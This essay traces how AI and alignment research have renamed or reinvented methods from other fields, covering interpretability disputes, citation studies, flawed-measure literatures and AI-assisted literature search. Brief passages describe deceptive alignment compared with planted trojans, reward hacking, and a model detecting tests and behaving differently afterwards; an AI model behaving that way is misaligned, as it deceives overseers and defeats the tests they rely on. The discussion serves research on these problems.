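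Fields are unlikely to give up their vocabularies, because members benefit from them. Reagans, Burt and Liu note in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* that jargon can make a group more cohesive by reinforcing a shared identity, though it hinders communication with outsiders.

### What AI researchers cite

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, followed citations from 1950 onwards in a large database of academic papers. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Social scientists' citations of AI research have also not kept pace with its growth. Frank and colleagues suggest that AI research has become harder for outsiders to follow because researchers prefer specialised conferences to journals and companies do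 a growing share of the work.

The newest detailed figures are for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined about 77,000 papers in the field and their 3.1 million citations. They measured the variety of fields cited with an index, where 0 means all citations go to one field and higher numbers mean a more even spread. The index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record. Fewer than 8% of the citations went to linguistics, although both fields study language.

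Researchers in this area also cite few older papers. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues found that about 62% of the papers cited in natural language processing had appeared in the previous five years and only about 17% were more than ten years old. In *Citation Amnesia* (2024), Wahle and colleagues studied about 240 million papers from 20 fields, up to 2023, and found that the average age of cited work had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in natural language processing and 5.5% in machine learning. They found that the growing number of new papers available to cite did not account for the trend.

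Low citation rates do not prove that researchers are unaware of older or outside work. Programmers use reverse-mode differentiation every day through standard software, and few cite anyone for it. A language researcher may likewise learn a statistical method from a computer science paper and cite only that paper.

Researchers who cite many fields can still miss the relevant one. Early AI research drew on an unusually wide range of subjects, but neural network researchers missed the backward pass that control theorists were using in the 1960s. An index of citation variety would rise by the same amount whether a researcher added ten citations to geography or ten to control theory.

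### How successful transfers happened

People who knew both sides carried many of the results that did cross, as Guyon and Vapnik did at Bell Labs and Kirkpatrick at IBM. In both cases the earlier work was already in print, so it needed no new channel of publication.

Ho's place on Werbos's committee shows that having such a person nearby was not always enough. Ganguli's small estimate for mathematics and physics also suggests that one scientist's move usually has a modest effect, so famous cases like Vapnik's are a poor guide to what the average migrant achieves.

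An idea can reach many more people when it is translated well into the receiving field's terms. Hopfield's paper, written for physicists, reached a wide audience that Amari's earlier paper had not. Both papers presented the same idea, so the comparison is close to fair, although Hopfield also had better timing.

Forney's trellis diagram made Viterbi's algorithm much easier for coding engineers to understand. Factor graphs later let a reader who knew one field's method learn the related methods in other fields without starting again. But coding theorists had found the link between their decoding methods and Pearl's algorithm before the factor graph paper appeared, so the paper made an existing connection easier to teach and use.

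Working demonstrations helped persuade people who doubted that a method was practical. Heller's simulations did this for Viterbi's decoder. At Bell Labs, the group could use Boser's program to quickly test Guyon's suggestion about kernels, despite Vapnik's resistance.

Software can go unnoticed as easily as a paper, though. Griewank had to rediscover the reverse mode seven years after Speelpenning had automated it.

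It is hard to say how much each of these things contributes, because people remember successful transfers and forget failed ones. If half of all good tutorials bring a method into a new field, a historian who studies only those will conclude that tutorials always work. Ganguli's study avoids this problem for migration by including the papers of scientists who did not move to the United States, but the evidence for tutorials and software comes mainly from cases that worked.

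Hotz and Miller's shortcut shows that a result can cross between fields without a researcher moving with it, though this one took 24 years to cross. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger presented it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning and tested it on problems that AI researchers already used, so their readers could see how fast it was without first learning the economists' vocabulary.

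## Has alignment research repeated work that already existed?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, have repeated some existing work. But most of the documented cases involve new names for existing ideas or missing citations rather than independent reinvention. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from *interpretability*, the branch of alignment research that studies what happens inside neural networks.

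### Casper's charge

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, argued that people who study interpretability for AI safety had reinvented or renamed several lines of research. He posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a website where much of that community discussed its work. He had often heard people in the community advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature.

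One of Casper's examples was *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to recover the algorithm a network runs from its weights and internal signals. Researchers propose an algorithm, then test whether the network uses it. Casper argued that proposing the algorithm is much like *program synthesis*, an established branch of computer science in which software writes a program to fit a specification or a set of examples. Specialists in program synthesis already knew that their methods break down on large problems. Other researchers had built automatic tools for turning networks into decision trees or short programs, while the safety researchers were still working through small cases by hand.

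Program synthesis from examples and reverse engineering a network are similar problems, but they differ in what counts as a solution. Suppose a network computes x² − 1. Program synthesis can accept either "square x and subtract 1" or "multiply x − 1 by x + 1", because both give the same answer for every x. Someone reverse engineering the network wants the one it uses. Casper's comparison with translating between programming languages is closer, because a translator has the original code. One commenter thought the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. That seems right, since Casper did not point to any algorithm that both fields had developed. His warning about large problems could still have saved people time.

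### Superposition and disentanglement

Casper's most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about law, and whether it is about cooking. The layer can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

law = (−0.5, 0.87)

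cooking = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value now depends on all three features. Safety researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic* and the crowded arrangement *superposition*. Superposition works well if the features rarely occur together. A French text about law produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly opposite to the direction for cooking.

Other machine learning researchers had been studying "entangled" representations since at least 2012 and had developed many methods to disentangle them. In a simple entangled layer, two features might point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so that both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron. But if there are three features and only two neurons, no rotation can do this. Both groups of researchers complained that single neurons mix several things, but superposition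 adds the explanation that the network has more features than neurons.

This explanation had precursors too. Casper pointed to a 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and the lists of numbers representing them as superpositions. In 1989, Simon Thorpe discussed how a group of neurons can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

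Chris Olah and his colleagues popularized the safety community's version in articles from 2017 and 2020. Casper thought they knew of the work on entanglement, since the 2020 article mentioned it, though without a citation. He found a 2022 discussion much more thorough. By his account, then, this was not an independent reinvention. Olah's group gave a known problem a new name and a partly new explanation.

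### Probes, trojans and pruned networks

Casper's other examples vary in strength. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which searches a language model's internal activity for a signal of whether the model treats a statement as true. It trains a small classifier on that activity, using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Casper objected that this was a form of *probing*, a well-known method of training classifiers on internal activity, and that the paper did not engage with earlier probing work in its references. This is a fair complaint about names and citations, but he did not show that anyone had already published the same training rule.

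Casper also compared *deceptive alignment* with *trojans*. A deceptively aligned model would behave well during training while pursuing a different goal, and misbehave later. A trojan is a harmful behaviour that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data, and it appears only in response to a trigger. Casper considered finding and fixing the two almost the same technical problem, though he added that many safety researchers already understood the connection. A commenter replied that deception is vaguer, because it depends on how the model reasons and need not cause a sudden change in behaviour. Researchers who plant a trojan also know its trigger, so they can check whether a detector finds it. They can't test a detector this way on a deceptive model, because nobody knows in advance what it should find.

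Finally, Casper warned that some searches for the important parts of a network amount to *network compression*, the practice of removing parts that a task does not need. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues had shown that removing parts of a network with random weights can be enough to make it perform a task. Newcomers needed to know this earlier result because it implies that a part that performs a task on its own may do something else inside the full network.

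### The case for some isolation

Several commenters defended what Casper criticised. One distinguished groups that merely use different terms, which happens in every field, from a group whose isolation wastes effort. The commenter asked for examples of someone claiming a method that was already in another paper, and argued that people publish on the same topic far more often than they repeat the same technical work. On this view, even starting from scratch can help a field progress.

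Replying under the username scasper, Casper accepted that reframing an idea can be productive. But he maintained that the new vocabulary for superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity", and said the difference in terms had confused and limited him personally. He also thought that disentanglement research had produced several valuable methods for building networks that are easier to interpret, while the safety community had produced none.

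The commenter asked for matching algorithms, but most of Casper's evidence was about shared problems and ideas. Isolation can still harm research when nobody duplicates an algorithm, as the pruning example shows. Zollman's simulations support the defenders only if someone eventually compares the two groups' results.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A reader of Casper's post pointed out the closest technical match. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test an explanation of how a network works. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues at Stanford had been publishing work on a similar test since 2020, based on a theory called *causal abstraction*.

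Suppose a network reads three numbers and answers yes if either of the first two is above 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number and component B checks the second. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, the network should still answer yes on the first input when A's output is replaced with its output on the second. Causal scrubbing makes many such replacements at once, wherever the explanation implies that they should not matter, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

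The Stanford group calls the same kind of replacement an *interchange intervention*, but also makes replacements that should change the answer. For the input (1, 6, 7), the network outputs yes because of the second number. Replacing B's output with its output for (8, 0, 4) should change the answer to no, because neither check then succeeds. The researcher makes the same change in the proposed explanation and sees whether its answer matches the network's.

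| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operation | replace internal values with those from another input | the same |
| Replacements made | also ones that should change the answer | only ones that should not matter |
| What the researcher compares | the network's answer with the explanation's | the network's average performance before and after |
| A component that feeds several others | sends the same replaced value to all of them | can send a different value to each |
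| Computing time as the explanation grows | linear for each test | can be exponential |

The basic operation is identical, but the algorithms differ enough to give different results for some explanations. For example, causal scrubbing always accepts an explanation that simply carries the whole input through to the end. Every detail then counts as important, so no replacements are allowed and the explanation cannot fail. The Stanford method can reject it. But causal scrubbing can expose errors that the Stanford method misses, because it can send different values along different paths.

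The related-work section of Redwood's post did not mention Geiger's group. When the reader asked why, a member of the Redwood team answered that they had known the group's Stanford work well before writing the post, thought it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. It is unclear whether they also knew the work before they designed the algorithm. Researchers who later compared the methods in detail said they had been developed mostly independently. Redwood therefore left out a citation, but it may still have reinvented the method independently.

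Redwood soon corrected the omission by crediting the earlier work it drew on. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, April 2023) discussed three papers by Geiger's group and explained how its method differed. It also showed that its calculation matches the *path-specific effect*, a measure that Judea Pearl had defined for causal models in general.

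The team also used causal scrubbing to check a popular account of how a small language model learns to continue repeated phrases. The simplest version of that account preserved 35% of the model's performance, and a more complicated version preserved 86%. In a later review on the same page, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, judged the negative results to be the main contribution. Those results led Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He also thought that few people had built on the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad.

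### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

If a network stores three features in two neurons, researchers need a way to recover the features' directions, and neuroscience and signal processing already had one. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges. They had a computer learn a set of patterns from which it could rebuild any small patch of a photograph by adding together just a few, and the learned patterns looked like edges. Engineers call such a set a dictionary, and they call finding one *dictionary learning* or *sparse coding*.

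The method represents each data point x as a sum of patterns d₁, d₂, … in amounts f₁, f₂, …, chosen to make this quantity small:

|x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ · (|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two.

In 2023 safety researchers applied *sparse autoencoders* to language models. These use the same sum and, in their basic form, the same loss. But classical sparse coding searches for the best amounts separately for each data point, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one step:

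fⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are numbers that it learns in training.

In the earlier example, the shortcut loses accuracy when two features occur together. Here, each w equals the matching feature's direction and each b equals 0. For a French text, x = (1, 0), and the step correctly gives 1 for French and 0 for the other two features. For a French text about law, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it identifies the right features but at half their strength. A search over non-negative amounts, with a very small penalty, comes very close to the right answer of 1, 1 and 0.

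No other weights would fix this. For the measurement of French to be unaffected by law or cooking, w for French would have to give zero when multiplied by either the law direction or the cooking direction. In two dimensions, only w = (0, 0) does both, and then the autoencoder cannot detect French at all. The single step loses accuracy as a result, but it makes processing billions of internal states practical.

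Deep learning researchers had already used sparse autoencoders in the 2000s. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) also lists work on sparse representations of language from 2018 onwards. In one of those papers, Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to make the numbers that represent words easier to interpret. The 2023 work was new in applying the method to the internal activity of modern language models and in finding that many of the recovered features made sense to people.

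Interpretability researchers took sparse autoencoders from earlier work rather than reinventing them independently. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic put "dictionary learning" in their report's subtitle, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues cited Olshausen and Field. The older term "sparse coding" also remains in use. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page with notes on a song about interpretability research, treats sparse autoencoders as the main example of sparse coding.

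### Two communities studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the shared background of the interpretability cases in their history of the field. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016, and in 2018 they started a workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image networks, to distinguish it from methods that highlight the pixels a network relies on. The approach was new in that field. In 2021 his group turned to language models, where an established community was already using similar methods.

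The newcomers often came from outside language research, and many worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know this community existed. Popular guides for newcomers, in turn, started their reviews of language model research in 2021 or 2022, which left out the older community's early work. Most of the missed material was free online and in English, unlike the Soviet books that nobody translated.

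The word "mechanistic" has come to have four meanings. It can refer to research that finds causal mechanisms, to any research on a model's internals, to the work of one particular community, or to interpretability in general. A newcomer who searches for the term may therefore be selecting one community's work without realising it.

The history of *activation patching* shows how this affects credit. The technique replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run, which is the same basic operation as an interchange intervention. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe an early use by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who studied how a model completes "The nurse said that". Changing "nurse" to "man" changes the next word from "she" to "he", and replacing one component's activity at a time shows which components carry the difference. Vig's group and Geiger's both applied the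 technique to neural networks in 2020, but a popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited it to a 2022 paper. As with backpropagation, readers learned the method from a later source and assumed it originated there.

Language researchers complained publicly about the repetition. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, an MIT researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Earlier work on language had already shown that probes can mislead. Without careful controls, some had seemed to find more information in random representations than in trained ones. Anyone who missed those papers could easily make the same mistake.

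Saphra and Wiegreffe both worked in the older community, so they have a stake in its claims. But they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and they describe the discovery of *induction heads*, pairs of components that together continue repeated patterns, as going beyond earlier studies of single components. Their evidence for reinvention is mostly individual complaints and similarities between methods. They did not count how many papers repeated a published result.

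### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures a different division, between safety and ethics researchers, by studying who writes papers with whom. By its definitions, safety researchers work on problems such as loss of control and robustness, while ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability and present harms.

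The researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

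Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations join two people from the same side. The figure is 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. These three figures fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out everyone who has worked on both subjects. For every 100 collaborations within safety, there would then be about 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, and 177 out of 213 is 83%. If the same people had paired up at random, the figure would be about 51%, so the division is real. But 51% of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects, and we can learn little about them from the 83.1% figure.

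The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller interpret this as a fragile dependence on a few people, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors.

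Safety and ethics researchers are less connected through co-authorship than they would be by chance, which is the clearest sign of distance between the two groups. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group connect, compared with 21.5% when the group labels are assigned at random.

None of this shows that either side repeats the other's work. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, not citation, and people can read papers by researchers they never work with. They also left out forums and preprints, where much of the safety community's interpretability work first appeared. They do suggest places to look for overlap, such as "transparency" in ethics research and "interpretability" in safety research, which both concern models that people cannot understand. So far that is only a shared idea, and finding a duplicate would require comparing particular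 methods.

### Has citation improved?

The two interpretability communities are in much closer contact than they were when Casper wrote. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out a joint research agenda. Casper and Geiger were both co-authors, alongside researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety organisations and several universities. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September after open review. In August 2025, Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) as a discussion paper for a meeting of academic and industry researchers organised by Anthropic and another AI company, Goodfire. Potts had helped to develop causal abstraction and was one of the researchers whose work Redwood had failed to cite.

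References in individual papers have also become more complete. *AtP* (2024), which presents a faster form of activation patching, cites four years of work by Geiger's group. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites both causal scrubbing and causal abstraction. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) gives causal interpretability a single history, starting with backpropagation. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) concludes that the clash over rediscovery led to a productive exchange and encouraged both sides to combine their methods.

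More recent work often treats the methods as a common set. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, examines activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and finds that researchers often leave key assumptions unstated. For example, researchers may identify the components that matter for a task without saying whether they assume that no others do.

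Merging the vocabularies can create new confusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists "causal tracing" and "interchange interventions" as other names for activation patching. They share the basic operation, but the original causal tracing method adds random noise to the input, whereas an interchange intervention uses values from a second, meaningful input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that this choice affects which components seem important. A reader who treats the names as exact synonyms could compare results from two different experiments as if they came from the same one.

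These examples are good evidence that people on each side now know of the other's work, but weaker evidence about how often the average paper cites it, because nobody seems to have counted citations between the two communities before and after 2023. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences but still rarely published at specialised language research venues.

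### Deliberate imports

Alignment researchers have also looked for ideas in other fields and credited their sources. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, applied the theory of *incomplete contracts* to AI. Economists had long studied why no contract can cover every situation. A worker whose contract mentions only moving boxes will still walk around a vase, because law and custom fill in what the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Contracts and rewards both leave out things that matter, but a robot has no customs to fall back on unless someone builds them in.

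Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences, which companies also do when they train reward models on comparisons from different people. They use the formula that Zermelo devised for chess players. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when those people disagree, this training implicitly follows the *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

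If six of ten people rank three chatbot answers A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A, then A wins 12 pairwise comparisons, B wins 14 and C wins 4. A reward model trained equally on all these comparisons will therefore score B highest, although six of the ten people prefer A to B. Social choice theorists had studied such conflicts for more than two centuries. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer, who had long worked on the computational side of voting, and his colleagues urged alignment researchers to use this work when deciding whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

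*Safety cases* came from engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators began to require them for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the nuclear and aviation industries use them too. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues adapted the format to advanced AI. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, they added a fourth argument based on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

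Alignment research can borrow the format from engineering more easily than it can borrow the evidence. An engineer can test a thousand copies of a valve and expect the next one to behave similarly. But a capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards, so good test results alone do not establish that it is trustworthy.

These examples cannot show whether deliberate imports are more common than reinventions, because authors usually announce an import, which makes it much easier to find. They resemble the successful transfers in older fields because Gillian Hadfield and Conitzer already knew the literature they were bringing in.

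## How can an alignment researcher find work that goes by another name?

An alignment researcher who doesn't know another field's terms can still search its work by describing the problem. AI tools have made such searches much easier since 2025, because they accept a whole problem statement instead of a few keywords. But in 2026 tests, even the best tools missed about half of the papers that experts had chosen.

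### A search procedure

1. Restate the question without the field's vocabulary. A search for "reward hacking" mostly returns papers by people who already use that phrase.
2. Write down its mathematical form. Rust and Ziebart had different names for everything in their models but arrived at the same two formulas.
3. List who else would have faced the problem. People study what their work forces on them, so a list of occupations is also a list of places to look.
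4. Collect those people's terms, preferably from a textbook or survey, which often gives several names for one idea.
5. Follow citations both ways, back to the works that a good paper cites and forward to later works that cite it. Authors often cite papers that use different words from their own.
6. Search in other languages. An English search would have missed Kozinets's widest-gap algorithm.
7. Ask a specialist, using the restated question. Specialists can recognise a problem from its description, and they know results that nobody thought worth publishing.
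8. Check that the assumptions match. A theorem may depend on a condition that the new problem breaks.
9. Decide when to stop, since no search can prove that nothing exists.

Few searches follow this list in order. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends searching in rounds, because the first papers found supply new terms, authors and citations for the next search.

### Restating a question about flawed measures

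Alignment researchers want to know what happens when training pushes a system hard towards an imperfect measure of what people want. Their names for the bad outcomes include "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "overoptimisation". In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the problem with two reward models. The first stood in for human judgement, and the second was trained on its ratings and served as the imperfect measure. As they optimised harder for the second model's score, the first model's score rose and then fell.

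In ordinary words, the question is how good an option will be if someone picks it because it scored best on a flawed test. A headteacher or a drug company could ask the same question.

For the mathematical form, let V(x) be the true value of option x and E(x) the test's error. The score is

M(x) = V(x) + E(x)

and whoever chooses sees only M. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any option's score is then true value and half is luck.

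Now suppose one option in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it a score of 20, although its true value is 0, the average for all options.

| Options compared | Winner's average score, no fault | Winner's true value, no fault | Winner's true value, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

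If the scores contain only random errors, choosing from more options makes the winner fall further short of its score, but the winner still gets better. If the scoring has a bug, more options help at first, but eventually one of them almost certainly triggers the bug and the whole gain is lost. The researcher can therefore look for work on winners that fall short of their scores and work on winners that get worse as the number of options grows.

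### Four fields with the same problem

Central bankers, employers, investors and doctors all have to act on measures they can't fully trust, and each group has its own literature on the subject.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, where the past relationship between interest rates and the demand for money no longer held. A year later, the American psychologist Donald Campbell published a similar warning about social statistics, including test scores. AI researchers already use the name *Goodhart's law*. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms it covers: random error, a relationship that fails at extreme values, a measure that does not cause what people want, and deliberate gaming. Their paper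 is a good starting point for following citations. The law is only a warning and does not give the point at which a measure fails. It also came from a setting where banks and borrowers changed their behaviour in response to policy, whereas the options in the table do not react to anything.

Employers have the problem when they can measure only part of a job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 as a *multitask* incentive problem. Suppose a tutor on a fixed wage willingly works eight hours a week, four on test practice and four on reasoning, and the benefit to pupils is the product of the hours spent on each, 4 × 4 = 16. If the school introduces a bonus for test scores and the tutor switches to ten hours of test practice alone, the benefit falls to 10 × 0 = 0. This can happen even if the test is perfectly accurate, because it doesn't measure reasoning. Holmström and Milgrom's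 remedies include weaker bonuses, and separate jobs for the tasks an employer can measure and those it can't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pointed alignment researchers to this work in their paper on incomplete contracts. Weaker bonuses transfer poorly to AI, though, because they rely on something like the professional pride that may keep a tutor teaching reasoning.

Decision analysts study the disappointment in the third column of the table. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. They showed that even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is usually too high. Oil engineers had described a similar "winner's curse" in auctions in 1971, so the researcher can search for that term too. Smith and Winkler suggest moving each estimate towards the average before choosing, by an amount that depends on its reliability. In the example without the fault,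 that means halving every score. This corrects the expectation, but it can change which option wins only if some estimates are more reliable than others. It also doesn't fix the fault, since a score of 20 becomes 10 and still beats everything else.

Doctors often can't wait years to find out whether a drug saves lives, so they measure something they can observe sooner, called a *surrogate endpoint*. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death after a heart attack. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking these drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

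An alignment researcher could apply Prentice's condition directly by collecting answers with the same reward model score from a lightly trained chatbot and a heavily trained one, then asking people to rate them. If people rate the heavily trained chatbot's answers lower, the score has failed as a surrogate. The comparison with medicine is limited because a drug company tests a few compounds, while training involves trying a vast number of small changes to a model. Doctors can also count deaths, whereas there may be no final, reliable measure of whether an AI system does what people want.

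The order in which a researcher finds these literatures could affect their conclusion. The heart drugs and the tutor's bonus show that hard optimisation can be worse than no optimisation at all, but someone who stopped at the optimizer's curse might decide that it only produces worse results than expected.

### Words, citations and Russian planners

Researchers disagree about whether to search by keywords or by citations. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that keyword queries miss most of the relevant papers. A program that read the whole starting paper and repeatedly followed references found about ten times as many. But Méndez Isla, Mauro and Kozlowski (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research*, tested two keyword methods and two citation methods for collecting work that combines neuroscience and computer science, and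 the keyword methods found more relevant papers and fewer irrelevant ones.

The difference between the two tasks can explain much of this. Keywords work well for two established fields because anyone can list their standard terms. Citations are more useful to a researcher who does not yet know which field to search and so has no such list. But citations fail when two groups have never cited each other, so the procedure uses both keywords and citations.

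A search in Russian is worth the effort for researchers studying flawed measures. Soviet planners judged factories largely by gross output, or *val*, and a factory with a target in tonnes had a reason to make heavy goods. In 1962 the economist Evsei Liberman argued in *Pravda* for judging factories mainly by profitability, which started a national debate about targets. The participants could draw on the experience of a whole economy, but a search for "reward hacking" would not find their work.

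### Undiscovered public knowledge and search by analogy

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that two published findings can imply a third that nobody knows, because nobody has read both. He called this *undiscovered public knowledge*. Many AI search tools are based on this idea.

Swanson's best-known example connected two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial in 1989 supported this for some patients.

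His method, now called *literature-based discovery*, starts with a topic A, finds the terms B that appear in papers about it, and then looks for other topics C whose papers share those terms. It produces far too many candidates. If A has 1,000 linked terms and each of these has 1,000 links of its own, the program has up to a million chains to rank. It also needs the papers on A and C to use the same term for B. Both groups of papers discussed "blood viscosity", and if one had used another name for it, the method would have missed that link.

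Search by analogy is meant to avoid this weakness. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that a good analogy matches the relations between things, even when the things themselves differ. In 2017 Tom Hope and colleagues applied a similar idea to product descriptions. Their program represented each product's purpose separately from its mechanism, so a user could search for products with the same purpose but a different mechanism. For work on flawed measures, the purpose would be "choose well using an unreliable score", and the mechanism could be a bonus, a drug trial or a reward model.

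Large language models can make such matches from a plain statement of the problem. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy describes giving OpenAI's GPT-5 a new theorem about what he and his co-authors called a "ratio cover". This is a small set of points that stands in for a much larger one. For every point in the larger set, some point in the small set is nearly as large, or larger, in every coordinate. GPT-5 replied that this was essentially an "approximate Pareto set", a term from research on decisions with several goals, and cited a paper from 2000. The paper looked unrelated at first, and the mathematicians could have mistaken it for one the model had made up. After working through its proof, they saw the connection and used it to extend their own theorem.

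### The Erdős problem searches

The largest trial of this kind of search began with a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, lists more than a thousand problems that Paul Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved. He explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* that "open" only means he is unaware of a paper that solves the problem.

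In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. It came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, so checking the citing papers by hand would have taken a very long time. He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the web page, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then ran similar searches for every open problem on the site and found published solutions to ten. Sellke's post at the time also mentioned partial results on eleven others, though their later chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* lists ten.

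Some of these solutions would have been very hard to find with keywords. Problem 515 is about integrals of a certain kind of smooth function. A 1984 paper contained a proof of a more general result about "subharmonic" functions, but didn't mention Erdős or his problem. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a side comment in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke, and was overlooked even in a published review of the paper. Most of the work behind that comment was in a 1959 paper he wrote in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

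OpenAI then embarrassed itself by announcing these literature finds as discoveries. Kevin Weil, a vice-president of the company, wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how Weil's claim grew out of a modest first post that had described a literature search.

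The searches themselves succeeded. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly through literature search.

### Proofs that turned out to be old

People soon made a different mistake by announcing an AI system's own proof before finding out that someone had already published one. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem, number 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question. Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

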